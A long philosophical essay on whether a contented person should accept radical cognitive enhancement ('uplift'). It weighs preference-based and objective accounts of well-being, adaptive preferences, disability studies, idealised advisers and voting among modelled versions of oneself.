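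Some theorists conclude that such comparisons between scales have no meaning. Others reply that we make them all the time, for example when we give the last slice of bread to the hungrier child. We could look for a common unit by asking both versions of Ines to rate something familiar, such as a day of toothache. But uplift might change how much a toothache bothers her, so we couldn't rely on this method.

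It is also unclear which selves should count, because the uplifted Ines will exist only if Ines accepts. If she declines, her future self will be an older, ordinary Ines, who might still give staying a score of 8. We could let each outcome be scored only by the selves who would exist in it. Staying would then score 8 whatever the weight *w*, and uplift, still at 3 + 6*w*, would score higher only if *w* exceeded 5/6.

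The weights cannot depend only on how pleased the future self would be. A pod person might also score staying at 1 and conversion at 9, so with equal weights the sum would be higher for becoming one. Ines might give a future self more weight if it had reached its values through reasons she could follow, and less if the procedure had installed them. Pettigrew also uses his weighting approach to look for a better test of when a nudge is legitimate.

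### Which traits people are willing to enhance

Psychologists have asked people about changes smaller than uplift. Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008) ran four studies of young, healthy people's willingness to take drugs that would improve their own traits. Participants were much more reluctant to enhance traits they considered fundamental to the self, such as social comfort, than to enhance ones they considered less fundamental, such as concentration.

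In a study described in Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008), participants ranked 19 traits by how fundamental they are to identity. Reflexes, rote memory and wakefulness ranked lowest, and self-confidence, empathy and kindness ranked highest. Participants were reluctant to enhance fundamental traits, most often because of a concern for authenticity. The study compared people's willingness to enhance different traits, and a 2009 post on the philosophy blog *Philosophy, et cetera* warns that the result does not support the popular claim that few people want more empathy.

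These results support Davies's view that people want to protect what they think makes them who they are. But Agar thinks radical cognitive enhancement is especially dangerous, and participants were relatively willing to enhance cognitive traits. They may be right that these traits are less central to the self, or they may not realise how much a change in their thinking could change what they care about. An experiment by Kappes, Cohn and colleagues, reported in *Beyond attention* (2026), gives some support to the second possibility. Methylphenidate, a drug that some healthy people take to improve their performance, made healthy adults less dishonest.

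Riis and colleagues also found that wording affected the answers. When advertisements described a drug as enabling the fundamental self instead of enhancing it, people became more interested in changing a fundamental trait and no longer preferred to change less fundamental ones. Their reluctance to change fundamental traits may therefore have been shallow. Or they may have wanted a drug that would help them act like the person they felt they already were, which would fit Agar's argument well.

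Other studies suggest that people are quite willing to change but don't see a need to change everything. The Psychologist cites a 2016 study in which 78% of people wanted more of at least one of the five broad personality traits that psychologists commonly measure, such as extraversion or conscientiousness. It also reports that Jessie Sun and Geoffrey Goodwin surveyed 800 people and found them less interested in improving moral traits, such as honesty and compassion, than other traits. In a study of enhancement pills reported by Gizmodo, participants who felt uncomfortable about taking them mostly said they had no need to, and fewer mentioned safety. Ines would probably say the same about uplift, but all these people were considering much smaller changes than the one she is offered.

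### What researchers could find out

Researchers could test many of Agar's predictions if some people chose uplift. Before the procedure, they could record what the volunteers valued and which changes each would regard as a serious loss. Several years later, they could check whether those changes had happened and compare the volunteers with similar people who had declined, since people also lose friends and change their minds without uplift. Ines would learn more from this than from a survey of how glad the volunteers were. If most volunteers still confided in their old friends and cared about what they had valued before, she would have much less reason to fear uplift.

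Suppose instead that half of them had lost interest in the things they had named, and were happier than ever. Agar would say they had suffered the losses they feared and could no longer see them as losses. An enthusiast would say they had outgrown their old interests. The two disagree about how much weight a person deciding whether to be uplifted should give to the opinion of their uplifted self. More interviews would not settle that, so Ines could accept every finding in the study and still decline.

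## The case for judging by the person's good and not by preference

Agar and the enthusiast disagree about which version of Ines to listen to. A third party could say that whether uplift is right depends on whether it would make her life better, not on what either version wants. If health, knowledge and friendship are good for people, they are good for Ines whatever she wants now, would ideally want or will come to want. Her wishes are still evidence of what is good for her, since people often want what is good for them.

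The philosopher James Griffin took this side when he said that it is only reasonable to desire what is good. Shemmer notes that major philosophers from Hobbes onwards based the good on desire instead, because attempts at an independent account of goodness kept failing. Anyone who judges uplift by the person's good therefore has to provide such an account.

### Three accounts of a good life

Perfectionists hold that a good life develops the capacities central to human nature, such as reasoning and carrying out long-term plans. Uplift would raise these capacities, but perfectionists disagree about whether human nature limits how much raising them can improve a life. If it does, Tomas, who has never had language, could gain a great deal from ordinary speech and understanding, while Ines might gain nothing from a memory a thousand times better. Without such a limit, both could gain from any increase.

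Torbjörn Tännsjö (2009) argues that there is no evidence that cognitive enhancement would in itself improve lives, whether we judge them by pleasure, satisfied desires or a reasonable list of goods. Only an extreme perfectionism, which he finds implausible, could support the claim that it would. A better memory might help Ines write a book, but on his view the memory would be valuable only as a means.

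Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, typically including friendship, knowledge and achievement, improve a life whether or not the person wants them. We could assess uplift item by item, but if Ines would gain knowledge and lose friends, we could not tell from the list alone how to weigh one against the other. Critics also complain that the lists are untidy. The perfectionist Thomas Hurka replies in *Value Theory* (2014) that unifying our values makes a theory more appealing but does not justify leaving out things that seem clearly valuable.

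Martha Nussbaum's capabilities approach concerns what people are really able to do and be. Her list includes living a life of normal length, having good health, using one's imagination, forming attachments and playing. She thinks a just society would bring everyone up to a threshold in each, and then let people decide which abilities to use. Tomas is below several thresholds, so he has a strong claim to be helped, but the thresholds give little guidance on going far beyond them. The freedom to leave an ability unused suits a longer life better than a different mind, because Ines would have to do all her thinking with the new mind.

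### Preferences shaped by a lack of options

The main argument for these accounts is that deprivation can shape what people want. In the fable, a hungry fox cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Jon Elster uses the fable in *Sour grapes* (2016), first published in 1983, to ask why satisfying people's wants should be the test of a just choice if people adjust their wants to what they can get. A utilitarian who counts only satisfied wants would see no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox, since the fox thinks they are sour. But the fox thinks so because he believes he cannot have them, so his opinion can hardly justify keeping them from him. Elster calls preferences formed this way adaptive.

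Ines's mother may have adapted her preferences to her loss when she gave up her career and turned to contentment. Suppose someone had later offered her the career again and she had declined. If we idealised her preference by giving her more facts about the work, she would probably still decline, because she already knew the work well, and the effect of the loss on her preference would remain.

We could instead remove her preference for contentment because the loss produced it, but we would then have to explain why we would keep a preference that came from a good teacher or a happy marriage. The natural explanation is that the career was good for her and losing it was bad. This relies on a view of her good, which idealised preferences were supposed to make unnecessary.

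A defender of idealised preferences could suggest telling the mother how her ideal arose and letting her decide whether to keep it. This is a good reply when the person has other standards that deprivation left intact, but it is weaker when a lifetime of deprivation has taught someone to expect nothing, since they may understand exactly how that happened and see nothing wrong with it.

Khader (2011), in *Adaptive preferences and women's empowerment*, offers a different account of adaptive preferences, developed for aid work with poor and oppressed women. She defines them, as quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, as preferences that are inconsistent with basic flourishing, that a person formed in conditions that do not favour flourishing, and that we believe the person might change after examining them and living in better conditions. Khader rejects Elster's view that such preferences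 have to be irrational or unconscious.

Khader describes three mistakes outsiders make. They may assume that someone making the best of a bad situation would choose the same thing if better options were available. They may treat flourishing as a single quantity and overlook forced trade-offs. For example, a woman who risks HIV to avoid angering her husband may care about her health but depend on him for income and safety. Outsiders may also mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation. To avoid these mistakes, Khader proposes starting from a deliberately vague idea of flourishing and working out the details with the people concerned.

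Ines already has a flourishing life by ordinary standards, so her refusal is not adaptive by Khader's definition. Her friends could call it adaptive only by raising the standard of basic flourishing to a level no human has yet reached. Everyone who has ever lived would then count as deprived, and the label would no longer distinguish Ines from anybody else.

### Whether a much better life is much in one's interest

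Even if uplift would greatly improve a life, it might do little for the person who now exists. McMahan reaches this conclusion in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* (2009) about people he calls radically cognitively limited. They are conscious, but their mental capacities and potential are no higher than those of the most psychologically developed animals.

McMahan argues that the strength of someone's present interest in a future good depends on how good that future would be and how closely the person's present mind is connected to the mind that would enjoy it. The weaker the connection, the more we should discount the good. Going from very low capacities to high ones always involves a large break in that connection, whether through enhancement or natural growth, so a radically cognitively limited adult has only a weak interest in gaining normal capacities.

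The discount could give Ines a stronger interest in the smaller of two improvements. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a greatly enhanced mind would add 100 units of good to her life, but her connection to the person who had it would be 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Her present interest in it would be 100 × 0.2, or 20. If fifty more healthy years would add 40 units, with a connection of 0.9, her present interest in them would be 40 × 0.9, or 36.

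McMahan admits that it is highly counterintuitive to say there is only a weak reason to give a cognitively limited person normal capacities. He thinks the reason is strong but impersonal, meaning it does not depend on the change being better for anyone in particular. Suppose a woman can have a cognitively limited child now, or wait a few months and have a different child with normal capacities. Most people think she has a strong reason to wait. But waiting would not benefit the first child, who would never exist, and McMahan argues that existing is not better for the second child than never existing. He thinks there is an equally strong reason to enhance a particular cognitively limited fetus, mainly so that a better life will be lived.

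If the same reasoning applied to Tomas, the main reason to uplift him would not be his own good. But we should be careful about applying it to him, because even without words he may recognise people, remember places and have lasting tastes. If those survived the change, he could have a considerable interest in what followed. The argument also supports uplifting him gradually and preserving his attachments, though McMahan's point about natural growth suggests that even a gradual change can leave a large gap between its beginning and end.

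An impersonal reason is a poor basis for overruling Ines, since it would mean changing her for the sake of a better life only weakly connected to hers. It is also hard to limit. McMahan leaves open whether there is a similar reason to enhance animals, and he rejects the idea that an individual's species determines what level of mental capacity is good for it. If he is right, it is unclear why the impersonal reason should support enhancement only up to the normal human level.

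Great uplift might also change a person's moral status. McMahan imagines "supra-persons", whose mental capacities exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals. If killing one innocent person were permissible only to save about a thousand others, he thinks it might be permissible to kill one to save 900 supra-persons. Allen Buchanan replies that enhancing the traits that make someone a person would produce an enhanced person, not a being of higher status. McMahan suspects this is right about mere increases in existing capacities, but thinks entirely new capacities, such as directly experiencing other people's mental states, might make a difference. He concedes that these speculations prove nothing.

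### Contented lives with fewer abilities

Philosophers of disability have a strong objection to outsiders who claim to know a person's good better than the person does. Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?*, examines Elizabeth Barnes's version. Suppose a deaf woman says she values being deaf, and a sceptic replies that she has merely adapted to it. Barnes points out that, on Nussbaum's understanding of adaptive preferences, the sceptic has to assume that deafness is bad or less than ideal, which is what the two disagree about. She also argues that the same reply could dismiss the contentment of gay people or women, and that majorities have often been wrong about how well minorities live.

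Marsh accepts much of this but thinks the comparison with other minorities proves less than Barnes thinks. The sceptic need not dismiss the contentment of gay people, because she can deny that being gay is bad for anyone. He also points out that many people distrust hermits who say they lose nothing by being unable to enjoy relationships, although hermits are a minority too. He distinguishes between saying that one is happy being deaf and saying that one would be no better off hearing. Someone deaf from birth has good evidence for the first claim but has never experienced hearing, which the second claim is partly about. Likewise, Ines can report that she is content but not that uplift would leave her no better off.

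The best-known study of such contentment is *The disability paradox* (Albrecht and Devlieger, 1999), which used semi-structured interviews with 153 people with disabilities. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% said that their quality of life was good or excellent, although most outside observers would think their daily lives undesirable. People's explanations of both good and poor quality of life shared two themes: a balance between body, mind and spirit, and harmonious relationships with others.

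The figure shows that people with serious disabilities often have good lives, but 45.7% of these respondents did not report a good or excellent quality of life. *Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'* (Gill, 1999), a list compiled with the campaign group Not Dead Yet, reports that 86% of people with high-level quadriplegia rated their quality of life as average or better, while only 17% of emergency staff expected that they would do so if they had the same condition. The 86% is not directly comparable with the earlier figure, because "average or better" is an easier standard to meet than "good or excellent".

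Some critics object to calling this a paradox. Koch (2000) titled a commentary on the study *The illusion of paradox*. *In the Literature* (2005), a comment in the American Medical Association's ethics journal, argues that healthy people find positive reports hard to believe because they have already described the people who give them as deprived. On this view, the problem starts with the assumptions behind researchers' questions.

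Other critics doubt that the positive reports are typical. Marsh cites Lucas (2007), who found that disability acquired later in life often permanently lowers well-being, even after people have adapted. He also cites a 2011 survey by Bruno and colleagues of people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed. The survey's title refers to a "happy majority", but 58% of respondents did not want to be resuscitated if their hearts stopped. Ellen Painter Dollar, who has a condition that makes her bones break easily, writes that she doesn't hate her life but does hate her disability. Her contentment with her life would be a poor reason to deny her a treatment she wants. Barnes (2009) likewise denies that her view permits withholding medical treatment for disability.

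In *Disability, rationality, and justice*, the philosopher Jessica Begon draws a related distinction between adaptive preferences that are unreliable guides to a person's well-being and those that are unreliable guides to what justice requires. Someone may therefore be right that her life is going well and still have a claim to opportunities she does not miss. This would support offering uplift to Ines, but it is no reason to treat her contentment as a delusion.

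Marsh's own argument for trusting how disabled people rate their lives is that scepticism is hard to limit to them, because the mental processes that might lead them to overrate their lives also operate in everyone else. If uplifted people said that Ines had merely adapted to her limits, she could reply that they had adapted to uplift, and that their gladness was no more reliable than hers.

### Goods that leave a person cold

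Defenders of preference can also reply, as Railton wrote, that it would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" to suppose that it might fail to engage the person at all. Fanciullo's *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare* gives the example of Ann, whose job bores her, whose family manipulates her and whose religion shames her. If nothing about her work, family or faith attracts her, it seems absurd to insist that they are good for her, even though such things may be good for many people.

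Many philosophers take Railton to mean that something is good for a person only if the person values it, or would do so under the right conditions. Fanciullo thinks this requirement is too strong, because babies and dogs probably cannot value anything, yet health and happiness are surely good for them. He proposes that something is good for someone only if having it involves some positive feeling, such as enjoyment, attraction or enthusiasm. A man who does not value friendship could still benefit from it if he enjoyed his friends' company. Merely being disposed to act is not enough. Fanciullo borrows the example of a man who turns on every radio he sees but finds nothing appealing in it, and is no better off for doing so.

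This version can include Tomas, who shows likes and dislikes, and it is compatible with an objective list as long as the items on the list involve such feelings. But uplift would change what Tomas is able to feel. Suppose it would give him the ability to follow complex music and a passion for it. If the music has to engage him as he is now, it cannot be good for him, and by the same reasoning a baby could not benefit from most of what adults enjoy. If it only has to engage him after the change, the music meets the requirement, but so would staring at wallpaper if a drug gave him a passion for it.

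Railton's wording requires only that the good would engage the person "if he were rational and aware". This does not settle the matter for Tomas, who might need much of the uplift to meet that condition.

A more useful test might be whether the new enthusiasm would grow out of something that already engages him. If Tomas rocks to a drumbeat and turns towards singing, a love of complex music would develop a pleasure he has now. He has no similar pleasure that an enthusiasm for the wallpaper would develop. People who know him well could look for such beginnings, but they could not look for the beginnings of a pleasure that no human has felt or can describe.

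## Whether there is one answer to what a person would ideally want

There may be several equally rational and well-informed versions of Ines, as on the trusteeship view, and they may want different things. People who ask what she would ideally want usually assume there is only one such version. Railton's phrase "if he were rational and aware" also seems to describe one person. On that reading, improving Tomas enough would lead to one idealized version of him, and we could find out what engaged that version.

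This hardly matters for small corrections. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, describes wanting to see a man hanged, then losing the desire on learning that the man is the defence attorney, not the accused. Loeb would lose it no matter who told him or what he had learned the day before. He also imagines giving up philosophy to become a lifeguard, which would appeal to him less if he learned that lifeguards earn even less than philosophers. But he might also learn that lifeguards sleep better, and his final view could depend on which fact he learned first and how strongly each one struck him. A decision about uplift would involve a great many facts like these, and Ines would need new abilities to grasp some of them.

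### Lives that one person cannot compare

Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, argues that nobody could have a "birds-eye point of view" on all their possible lives. Someone who had it would take in at once every point of view they would have while living each life. People often think such a view would let them choose well between those lives.

Choosing between licorice and peach ice cream is easy because eating one does not change a person's taste for the other. But choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness is partly a choice about which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. A person can appreciate the obtuse life from the inside only by failing to notice how others feel, and the sympathetic life only by noticing it all the time. An adviser who could do both would have to change character so completely that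 they would have no settled character from which to prefer one life to the other.

Ines's choice may be similar. Her present life is good partly because she finds it enough, while an uplifted life may be good partly because she would always want more. In a review of Rosati's paper, Norlin (1995) objects that Rosati never shows such an adviser to be impossible, only that trying to imagine one leads to vexing problems. The criticism is fair, since a former monk who now runs a nightclub can compare his two lives even though he can't feel devout and worldly at once.

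But the monk compares the two lives from the standpoint of his present character, and someone who had moved from the nightclub to the monastery might reach the opposite verdict with the same memories. So even if Rosati has not shown that the adviser is impossible, there may be several possible advisers with different characters.

Rosati also objects to choosing the adviser with the widest sympathies. To grasp how much a blunt woman hurts her friends, her adviser has to feel for those friends. But if the woman herself lacks empathy, she may not care what such an adviser wants. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate, who need not order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self wants her to.

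### Sampling lives in sequence

In 1994, the philosopher David Sobel argued that a person can evaluate some lives only by living them, so an adviser would have to try them out to learn what they are like. If the adviser remembers each life while living the next, the later lives will differ from the ones the person is choosing between. Ines can fall in love for the first time in each of her possible lives, but an adviser who remembered four earlier first loves would not experience the fifth as she would. Loeb adds that repetition could make the adviser bored, bitter or indifferent.

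The adviser could instead forget each life before starting another, then recover all the memories at the end. Sobel thought this would also fail, because someone who suddenly remembers a thousand lives does not see any of them as the person living it did. A quiet evening that satisfied Ines completely might seem trivial beside the memory of composing music on another planet. The shock might also drive the adviser mad, or make death seem better for the ordinary person than going on living. We could stipulate that the adviser stays sane, but anyone similar enough to Ines to speak for her might be unable to stay sane through the process.

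A defender of the forgetting method can instead ask the adviser an easier question, which is how satisfying each life felt while it lasted. Suppose the adviser cannot tell whether life X or life Y was more satisfying, or whether Y or Z was, but is sure that X was more satisfying than Z. Giving each life two points for a win, one for a tie and none for a loss still ranks them, with X at 3, Y at 2 and Z at 1. Different advisers would probably produce the same ranking, since they would all be reporting the same experiences. But a person's most satisfying life could be one of undetected cruelty, and she might be horrified at the thought of living it. Advisers who agreed about how the lives felt could therefore still disagree about which to recommend.

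Ines will also have different concerns at 30, 50 and 80, and a fully informed version of her at each age might give different advice. Sobel called this the problem of "too many voices". Choosing the advice from one age looks arbitrary, and combining the advice from all of them requires a rule for weighing one age against another.

The decision can also change the preferences used to judge it. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, considers someone who will prefer being unmarried if she marries, and married if she stays single. Whichever she does, she will think the other choice better, so her preferences provide no stable standard for how well off she would be. Ines may have the opposite problem, since she might be glad of her choice whether she accepts or declines. Bykvist thinks there is a more serious problem than instability. He argues that a theory risks contradicting itself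 if it uses a person's preferences to determine which of two things is better for her, and her desires to determine whether either is good for her.

Sobel and Loeb give the adviser human weaknesses, such as boredom and mental fragility, which an ideal adviser arguably would not have. If we removed every limitation, the adviser would have no difficulty sampling lives, but it would be less clear why its preferences should resemble Ines's. Murphy reports that Sobel thought the limitations these theories remove help to shape how people value things. For example, people cherish a friendship partly because they have time for only a few.

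### The form in which facts arrive

Brandt wanted people to bring the relevant facts to mind as vividly as possible. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, points out that people can represent the same fact in different ways, and that how they represent it affects how much it moves them. A person can learn about a famine from a table of figures, a photograph or one family's story. All three may be accurate, and each can be vivid in its own way. The facts do not determine which one an ideally informed person would have in mind.

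Velleman adds that no actual person can know everything, so anyone who did would need a substantially different mind. Many different changes to Ines's mind might make this possible, such as giving her a vast memory for images or for sentences. The question "what would she want if she knew everything?" may then have no single answer, because "if she knew everything" covers many possible minds.

Better reasoning might not remove the effect of presentation either. The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued this in 2016 against colleagues who assume that each person has consistent true preferences beneath their errors. In their opening example, cafeteria customers tend to take whatever is displayed prominently. One customer, Joe, takes cake when the cake is at the front and fruit when the fruit is. Many behavioural economists would say that he really prefers one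 of them and that the display sometimes misleads him into choosing the other.

Infante and his co-authors then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also complete information, unlimited attention and reasoning ability, and perfect self-control. He knows exactly how the display affects him, but it might still affect him, because seeing the cake first makes him feel more like eating it, and eating what he feels like eating is not an error of reasoning. In that case, a policymaker who wanted to follow SuperReasoner's preference would learn only that he prefers cake in one arrangement and fruit in the other.

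This dependence on presentation does little harm when the choice is between cake and fruit. It would be more troubling if Ines accepted uplift when someone described it as becoming more fully herself, but declined when they described it as leaving her old self behind. The advertisements that Riis and colleagues tested suggest that such wording can matter. Some people would settle on one answer if they heard both descriptions. But hearing both may not always be enough, because SuperReasoner knows about both arrangements of the counter and what he wants still depends on which one he sees.

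### Order and procedure

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith identifies two further sources of indeterminacy. The first is path dependence: the outcome of reflection varies with the order in which a person learns or experiences things. Two versions of Ines might read the same books and have the same experiences, but in different orders. One begins with a year among uplifted musicians, and by the time she studies her old friendships, she finds them a little dull. The other begins with the friendships, and later judges the musicians by how well they treat each other. Both end up with the same information, but each interpreted the later lessons in light of the earlier ones.

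Carlsmith also imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert him too, and has to decide whether an ideal process of reflection would include reading it. He might call it brainwashing beforehand, but after reading it he would say that it had opened his eyes. Full information seems to require reading the novel, unless we have some other reason to leave it out.

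The second source is the choice of procedure. Even with all the facts, an improved Ines would have to decide what to do when her desires conflict. Philosophers often recommend reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts general principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together. But people differ in how readily they give up a judgement to keep a principle simple, and the facts do not determine how readily they should. Even "galaxy Joe", Carlsmith's imagined version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, would have to make such choices.

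Scientists can test a method by whether it leads to the truth. Enoch gives the example of a watch, whose battery we have reason to check because the time does not depend on what the watch displays. If the time were whatever the watch displayed, a flat battery could not make it wrong. On theories that define a person's good as what an improved self would want, there is no independent correct answer against which to test the improvement. Railton's theory may avoid this problem, since the improved self in it only detects what is already good for the person.

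We could let Ines's present attitudes determine the procedure, but she may have no settled view, or be torn between trusting her intuitions and trusting her arguments. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that disagrees about which voting method is best to settle the question by a vote, using the best method. Ines could also be wrong about which procedure to trust. For example, someone might favour a procedure that made his current beliefs permanent, including the false ones.

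If we ask instead which procedure an improved Ines would choose, we first have to decide how to improve her. Requiring that she approve of the procedure afterwards does not help much, because a procedure that turned her into a pod person would also leave her grateful for it. A stricter rule might require ten copies of her to reflect for a thousand years, with another ten checking each step. Carlsmith asks why not use a hundred copies, or add more to check the checkers, and he finds no obvious place to stop.

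### Living with some disagreement

The different versions of Ines might still agree. Perhaps early differences would fade as each version learned the rest of the facts, and most reasonable procedures would lead to similar advice. Carlsmith accepts that this could happen, but nothing in the idea of full information guarantees it.

If the versions disagree, we could act only on the points where they agree. Carlsmith doubts that many versions of himself would want to devote their lives to eating bricks. Every plausible version of Ines would tell her not to drink petrol, and probably to avoid dementia. Breaking uplift into parts would produce more agreement of this kind, because a version that opposed a new range of emotions might gladly accept stronger bones. A vote on the whole package could hide that agreement.

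Another reply is to accept that "what Ines would ideally want" is vague. There is no exact number of hairs below which a man becomes bald, but some men clearly are bald. A theory of what people want need not be more precise than their wants are. This is a good answer to the complaint that we cannot rank two very similar lives. It is less satisfying if it is vague whether Ines would ideally want to accept or refuse uplift, because the two choices would lead to very different lives and she wants help choosing between them.

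We could also reduce the disagreement by improving Ines less. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to an adviser who knows everything about the person's options. He thinks Rosati might accept a theory that asks what a person would want if she knew all she was capable of knowing. Rosati herself describes "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. Ines could be calm and read the studies of uplifted people without any change of character.

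Loeb objects to limiting information to the science of a person's own day, because what is good for someone would then depend implausibly on when they lived. The limit also excludes the goods of uplifted life that Ines cannot picture, which are a large part of what she needs to judge. The versions of her would agree more under this limit because it leaves out much of what they disagree about.

### The parliament of selves

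Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson adapt a proposal by Bostrom to suggest how a future AI might estimate what a person values. The AI would model many versions of the person, starting from different ages and developing in different ways. Some of these versions would then negotiate in a parliament, where they could vote and trade support. For example, a version that cared intensely about old friendships could support longer life in return for a promise to protect those friendships.

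Muehlhauser and Williamson offer the parliament as a way to estimate what is good for someone, not as a definition of it. That makes it easier to defend, because an estimate can be useful without being perfect. The parliament answers the problem of too many voices by giving its members a way to reach a decision. Since no member has to live through all the lives, none has to forget and then remember them.

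Its members would still know only some of the lives from the inside, so they could misjudge the rest. Muehlhauser and Williamson also note that if most of a person's possible lives would drive them insane, a majority of randomly chosen members could be insane. But to exclude members for bad judgement, the organisers would have to decide what good judgement is. The members might also favour their own interests, for instance by recommending whatever would make the actual person most like themselves. And if the models were detailed enough to be conscious, whoever ran them would have obligations to them.

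### Ten versions of Ines

Suppose researchers could model ten idealised versions of Ines, all sane and fully informed. Six advise full uplift, three advise moderate enhancement and one advises no enhancement.

Under plurality rule, the option with the most votes wins. Full uplift has the most votes, and also a majority, so Ines should have it. Under a unanimity rule, she should change only if all ten versions approve. One of them objects to any enhancement, so she should stay as she is.

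The result of bargaining depends on how much each version cares and on what happens if they fail to agree. In the table, each version scores its favourite option 10 and its least favourite 0. Suppose the researchers will pick one version at random and follow its advice if the versions cannot agree. This gives a 60% chance of full uplift, a 30% chance of moderate enhancement and a 10% chance of none. The last column shows what this random choice is worth to each version.

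| Versions | No enhancement | Moderate enhancement | Full uplift | Random draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six who advise full uplift | 0 | 9 | 10 | 8.7 |
| Three who advise moderate enhancement | 5 | 10 | 0 | 3.5 |
| One who advises none | 10 | 6 | 0 | 2.8 |

For the first group, the draw is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.1 × 0, or 8.7. All ten versions would prefer moderate enhancement to the draw, so they could agree on it. This requires no common unit, because each version compares only its own scores.

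They could also agree on moderate enhancement with a one-in-four chance of full uplift. This would be worth 9.25 to the first group, 7.5 to the second and 4.5 to the last version, so everyone would still prefer it to the draw. The same is true of any chance of full uplift up to just over one half. Bargaining therefore narrows the options, but choosing among them requires a further rule.

Small changes can alter the result. If the first group rated moderate enhancement 7 instead of 9, the draw would be worth 8.1 to them, and they would refuse moderate enhancement on its own. If failure to agree meant no enhancement, the last version would already have its favourite outcome, so no bargain could improve on it. Ines would then stay as she is, even though the ten versions would give the same advice as before.

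Each rule therefore needs its own defence. The usual argument for following the majority assumes that there is a correct answer. If three people judge independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 65% of the time. But the ten versions are not independent, since they all began as Ines. And if her good is just whatever her idealised self would want, there is no separate correct answer for the majority to find.

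The number of versions on each side may also depend on how the researchers produced them. Suppose eight versions first learned about the pleasures of uplifted life, and six of these chose full uplift and two chose moderate enhancement. The other two versions first learned about Ines's friendships, and one chose moderate enhancement and the other chose none. If we gave each order of learning equal weight, full uplift and moderate enhancement would tie at 37.5%, and no enhancement would have 25%. Full uplift won the first count because more versions started with its pleasures, and it is hard to see why that should matter.

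The best argument for unanimity is that full uplift may be irreversible, so one well-informed objection is a reason to wait. But under unanimity, a single objection also leaves in place whatever would happen anyway. If Ines were losing her memory and one version in ten opposed treatment, the loss would continue. Bargaining takes account of how much each version cares, which seems fair, but somebody still has to justify what happens if the versions fail to agree. The versions cannot easily choose the rule themselves, because the six would probably vote for majority rule and the one for unanimity. On the trusteeship view, the actual Ines would choose which version to trust, and she might reasonably prefer one that had lost the vote.

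### Evidence about convergence

Experiments can show whether careful thought stops the order of cases from affecting people's judgments. In 2015, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman reported a study of professional philosophers who judged cases such as whether to kill one person to save several. The order of the cases affected the philosophers' answers at least as much as it affected those of other academics. Asking participants to pause and consider other versions of the case did not reduce the effect, and the effect was no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on the issues involved.

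This is evidence against the idea that expertise quickly produces stable answers. But the participants reflected for a short time on artificial cases, so the result shows little about what would happen if they spent years thinking about their own lives. Order might also matter less to someone like Ines, who holds a firm ideal.

Studies of group deliberation are somewhat more encouraging. Christian List and colleagues (2013) examined deliberative polls, in which randomly chosen citizens read balanced material and discuss an issue in groups. Afterwards, people's rankings of the options tended to fit better on a single scale, as political views often fit on a scale from left to right, though people could still disagree about where on the scale to be. The rankings of the ten versions of Ines fit a scale from no enhancement to full uplift, so majority votes among them cannot form a cycle in which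 A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, but the versions still disagree about how much enhancement is best.

Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues (2024) had groups of British participants discuss political questions with the help of an AI system, which wrote statements meant to express common ground and revised them after the participants criticised them. The groups ended up less divided than they began. However, people in a group may move together because they want to compromise or because they have heard the same persuasive statement, and neither reason would apply to separate versions of Ines who never met.

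A more direct test would give volunteers the same material about a major life change in different orders. Suppose that halfway through, 70% of those who began with the benefits favour the change, and 40% of those who began with the drawbacks do. If the figures were 56% and 54% once everyone had seen all the material, the effect of order on the group would have largely faded. If they stayed near 70% and 40%, path dependence would be a serious problem even for ordinary choices. Researchers would have to follow the volunteers for months, since an early difference could fade slowly or grow as people chose different friends and books.

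Similar averages would not show that each person would have reached the same answer by either route, because the order might push some people towards the change and others away from it, and these effects could cancel out. Nobody can learn the same thing for the first time twice, so researchers could not check this directly in any one person. Studying identical twins might help a little, but twins also have different experiences before a study begins.

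Such a study would also do little to answer Rosati's objection, because the volunteers would keep their ordinary characters. Researchers would learn more by following volunteers through uplift itself and varying the order in which they gained new capacities. Suppose one group gained reasoning first and another gained emotional range first. If both groups later gave the same advice to someone like Ines, the order would seem to matter less than Carlsmith fears. But they might agree either because they had discovered what suited her or because uplift had given them all the same new tastes.

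## Whether an enhanced self can speak for the person it came from

Suppose every idealised version of Ines advised her to accept uplift, whatever order that version had learned things in. These versions would have minds far more powerful than hers. If greatly enhanced minds tend to approve of great enhancement, their agreement might have little to do with Ines.

### The circularity

The problem arises when four claims are true together:

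1. Ines would ideally want uplift if and only if an idealised Ines would want it for her.
2. The idealised Ines needs certain capacities, such as a far larger imagination, to understand what uplift offers.
3. Those capacities are part of the uplift on offer.
4. Having the capacities changes how much a person values them, as well as how much she knows about them.

If all four are true, choosing the idealised Ines to judge uplift may already decide the answer. She could still advise against it, so the reasoning is not strictly circular. But it resembles deciding whether a town should merge with its neighbour by polling only the residents who have already moved to the neighbouring town. Some of them might vote no, but few people in the original town would think the poll was fair.

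A judge without the enhanced capacities would not be neutral. With an ordinary mind, Ines would not understand most of what uplift involves, and she might refuse it only because of what she could not imagine.

The fourth claim matters most. A larger imagination might only help Ines see what she was already disposed to love, in which case the idealised Ines would describe her values more accurately than she can. But if it also gives her new loves, the idealised Ines may not speak for her.

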